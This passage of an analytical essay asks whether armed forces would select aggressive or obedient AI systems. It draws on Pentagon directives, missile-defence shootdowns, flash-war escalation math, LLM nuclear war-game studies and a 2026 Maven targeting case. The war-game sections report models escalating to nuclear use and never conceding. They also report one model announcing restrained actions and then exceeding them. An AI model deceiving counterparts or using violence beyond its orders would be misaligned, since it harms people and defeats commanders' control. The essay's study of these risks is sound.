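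None of these comparisons establishes causation. War might teach boys to settle disputes with violence, or the lack of a government might allow both war and private feuds. But the comparisons do count against the idea that competition between groups is enough to remove violence within them. Modern armies rely instead on training, military police and courts to keep soldiers from attacking each other.

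Similarly, training software to defeat an enemy gives a developer no reason to expect it to be harmless to its own side. The developer would have to train and test for that separately.

### What armed forces ask for

Official documents describe the traits that armed forces want. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also says that a weapon should complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, should stop or ask for further instructions. The department's 2020 principles for AI add that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

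The department also wants speed. Its 2023 strategy for adopting data and AI lists "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains" among its aims. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. To meet the aims in these documents, a system would have to obey orders, distinguish targets from everyone else, act quickly and behave predictably.

These requirements penalize outbursts heavily. A patrol robot that shoots at a teenager for throwing a stone may kill a civilian, reveal the patrol's position and start a fight that the commander was trying to avoid. A robot that waits for permission causes none of this, and the army loses little by the delay if the stone did no damage, so an army that compares the two will keep the one that waits.

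The requirements also penalize planned violence that nobody ordered. A system that bombed a bridge because it had calculated that doing so would help would be as unacceptable as one that attacked impulsively. Military selection therefore differs from selection by a company that considers only its costs, because an army that follows its own rules rejects systems that use violence without orders.

But armies don't always follow their own rules, especially under the competitive pressure Hendrycks describes. The requirements also conflict, because checking a target delays the strike. A losing army may accept a system that misidentifies more targets if the system strikes sooner.

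### The commander's aggression and the system's own

Nobody would call a missile aggressive for hitting the building its operator selected. It is harder to decide whether an AI agent is aggressive when it figures out how to carry out an order.

The behavioral test from earlier can help if an investigator also reruns the situation without the order. If the agent attacks only when someone tells it to, and stops when told to, then its attacks depend on obedience and the planned aggression is the commander's. If it sometimes attacks without an order because an attack would serve its mission, it has an aggressive disposition of its own.

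The less detailed an order is, the more the agent has to decide. "Destroy the radar at these coordinates" leaves it little choice. "Make the garrison surrender by Friday" leaves it to choose between an offer of safe passage, a blockade and a threat to shell the town. If it regularly chooses the threat when the offer would work as well, the coercion comes from the agent, since the commander set only the goal. Two agents given the same order could differ in this tendency, so armies could select between them.

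Human groups divide the work similarly. In Wrangham's account of human evolution, executioners only had to be willing to act on a plan that others had made, and did not need an unusual appetite for violence.

Whether aggression comes from the agent's own disposition or its commander's matters when the system gets a new owner, though it makes no difference to the people under attack. An obedient agent is as peaceful or coercive as whoever gives it orders, so a copy that was safe under one commander may be dangerous under the next. An agent with an aggressive disposition of its own would bring that disposition to every job.

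### Where automatic reaction pays

Missile defense is an exception to the rule that armies want patient systems. A missile that skims the sea at 300 meters per second and comes into view 25 kilometers away reaches a ship in about 83 seconds. One that flies three times as fast takes 28. A crew that discusses each target will sometimes be too late, so navies and armies have for decades used defenses that can fire automatically. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of other autonomous weapons but exempts those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they aim at objects rather than people.

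The logic of such a weapon can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching object is a missile, *L* the number of people who die if a missile gets through, and *M* the number who die if the defense shoots down a friendly aircraft. Firing loses fewer lives on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*, or

*p* > *M* / (*L* + *M*)

If an object could be either a missile that would kill 50 people or an aircraft carrying two, the defense minimizes expected deaths by firing whenever the chance of a missile is above about 4 percent. If the aircraft could be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold rises to about 85 percent. A weapon tuned for the open sea may therefore fire far too readily near a civilian air route.

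During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, an American air defense system, shot down two allied jets. On March 23, a Patriot battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a missile aimed at radars, and that the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

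A Defense Science Board task force reviewed the Patriot system for the Pentagon in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But Iraq launched few missiles. Patriots engaged the nine that threatened the areas they defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to one per roughly 20,000 sorties and one per four or five missiles engaged. The task force recommended giving operators more control, so the mistakes produced some pressure toward restraint.

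Keeping people in control doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. Within minutes, the captain decided to fire, believing his ship was under attack.

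Fast defenses resemble reactive aggression because they respond at once to an apparent threat without weighing what each shot will gain. Destroying an unmanned missile harms nobody, so the resemblance matters when the target is a crewed aircraft or when the system also fires back at the launcher. Engineers have limited the reaction to certain speeds, directions and places, and an operator can turn it off. War can therefore favor a reflex that people have narrowed in advance, but it gives no reason to want a system that strikes back at insults or setbacks in general.

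### When automated systems react to each other

An automatic response that is useful against a missile can be dangerous when the opponent's systems also respond automatically. In *Army of None* (2018), the defense analyst Paul Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. He compares this to the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped prices recover, but Scharre points out that war has no equivalent institution that can pause both sides.

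In a simple model of such an exchange, one side answers each attack with *a* times the force it received, and the other with *b* times. Each full round multiplies the force by *a* × *b*, so the exchange grows when that product is greater than 1. If both sides answer with 20 percent more force than they received, the product is 1.44, and ten rounds multiply the force by about 38. If one side answers with 20 percent more but the other with 30 percent less, the product is 0.84, and ten rounds reduce the force to about a sixth.

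Neither army can tell from its own system whether the product of the two systems' response ratios is above one, because it also depends on the opponent's software. A system that looks restrained in tests against a mild opponent may escalate against a harsher one. An army could protect itself by setting its system to respond with much less force than it receives, but its planners may fear that this invites attack.

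In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describe a war game in which human experts commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. This was a single game with human players, so it shows that such escalation can happen but can't establish how often it would.

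Automation may also attract governments because it commits them to retaliate, which is the same reason anger can help a person bargain. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control. If so, a government might choose an automated system to make its threats more credible to the enemy, and accept a higher risk of war by mistake.

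### War games played by language models

Researchers have also had language models play national leaders. In an early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now several generations old. In each game, copies of one model governed eight invented nations. All five models escalated to some extent, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, even in some games that began without any conflict. Some built up arms against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

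Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out 21 simulated nuclear crises, with 329 turns in all. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and at the same time chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games that reached all-out nuclear war |
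|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more severe one to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

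The rules encouraged this because, on each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and enough territory won the game. A model that held back while its opponent escalated was therefore likely to lose, whether or not restraint would be wise in a real crisis. The win rates reflect this scoring system, and an army that selected models by such scores would discard the restrained ones.

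Threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those that reached tactical use. Escalation could still win because, under the simulation's rules, it gained territory even if the opponent did not give in. Without that rule, the same behavior might have lost.

Payne did not classify the attacks as reactive or proactive, and the games contain signs of both. Claude's conduct looks planned. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, which built trust, but at middle levels it went further than announced 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 responded to the payoff, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with a deadline, where waiting meant certain defeat. But most escalation followed escalation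 by the other side, so provocation may have contributed. Researchers could measure how much by replaying the same turn after a mild move by the opponent.

Other features of the design make it harder to infer the models' own inclinations from the games. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some scenarios presented the player's opportunity as one that might not come again. The models kept distinctive styles whichever leader they played, so the roles can't fully explain their behavior. Deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure can't be separated from that of the rest of the story. Even so, GPT-5.2's change is a warning for anyone who tests military systems, because the model would have looked safe in a test without a deadline.

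A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 responses from eight models to written multiple-choice scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8 to 22 percent of responses depending on the model.

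GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't fully explain the contrast. Part of it arises because one study counted games and the other counted single answers. If a model used nuclear weapons on 2 percent of turns, independently each time, it would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, but GPT-5.2 did so in 64 percent. The rest of the contrast is probably due to the setting, since Jensen and colleagues' scenarios had no opponent who kept attacking and no territory to win.

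The models in the same study were also inconsistent, which would matter to any armed force that wants predictability. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this for 42 percent of questions. Models also recommended a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of responses) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent). Jensen and colleagues note that some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies.

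An army that tested these models and kept the most consistent one might not get the most peaceful one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of responses.

None of these studies shows how fielded military systems behave. Jensen and colleagues point out that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may act differently from the model inside it. The models also played or advised national leaders, whereas armed forces mostly want systems that act as subordinates. The studies therefore did not measure whether a system attacks without an order or keeps attacking after an order to stop, although military requirements stress this trait most. Researchers could test it by having a commander order a model to hold fire, having the enemy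 provoke it, and counting how often it shoots anyway.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven sped up decisions that officers had to make, so its use is evidence that the military wanted speed and volume, not that the software was aggressive.

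Accuracy is in dispute. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

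At 1,000 targets a day, a 1 percent error rate would mean ten wrong targets. Commanders can count strikes the same evening, but finding out who was in a building can take months. By November 26, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab. An armed force that decides which systems to expand before it has such findings will reward speed more reliably than accuracy.
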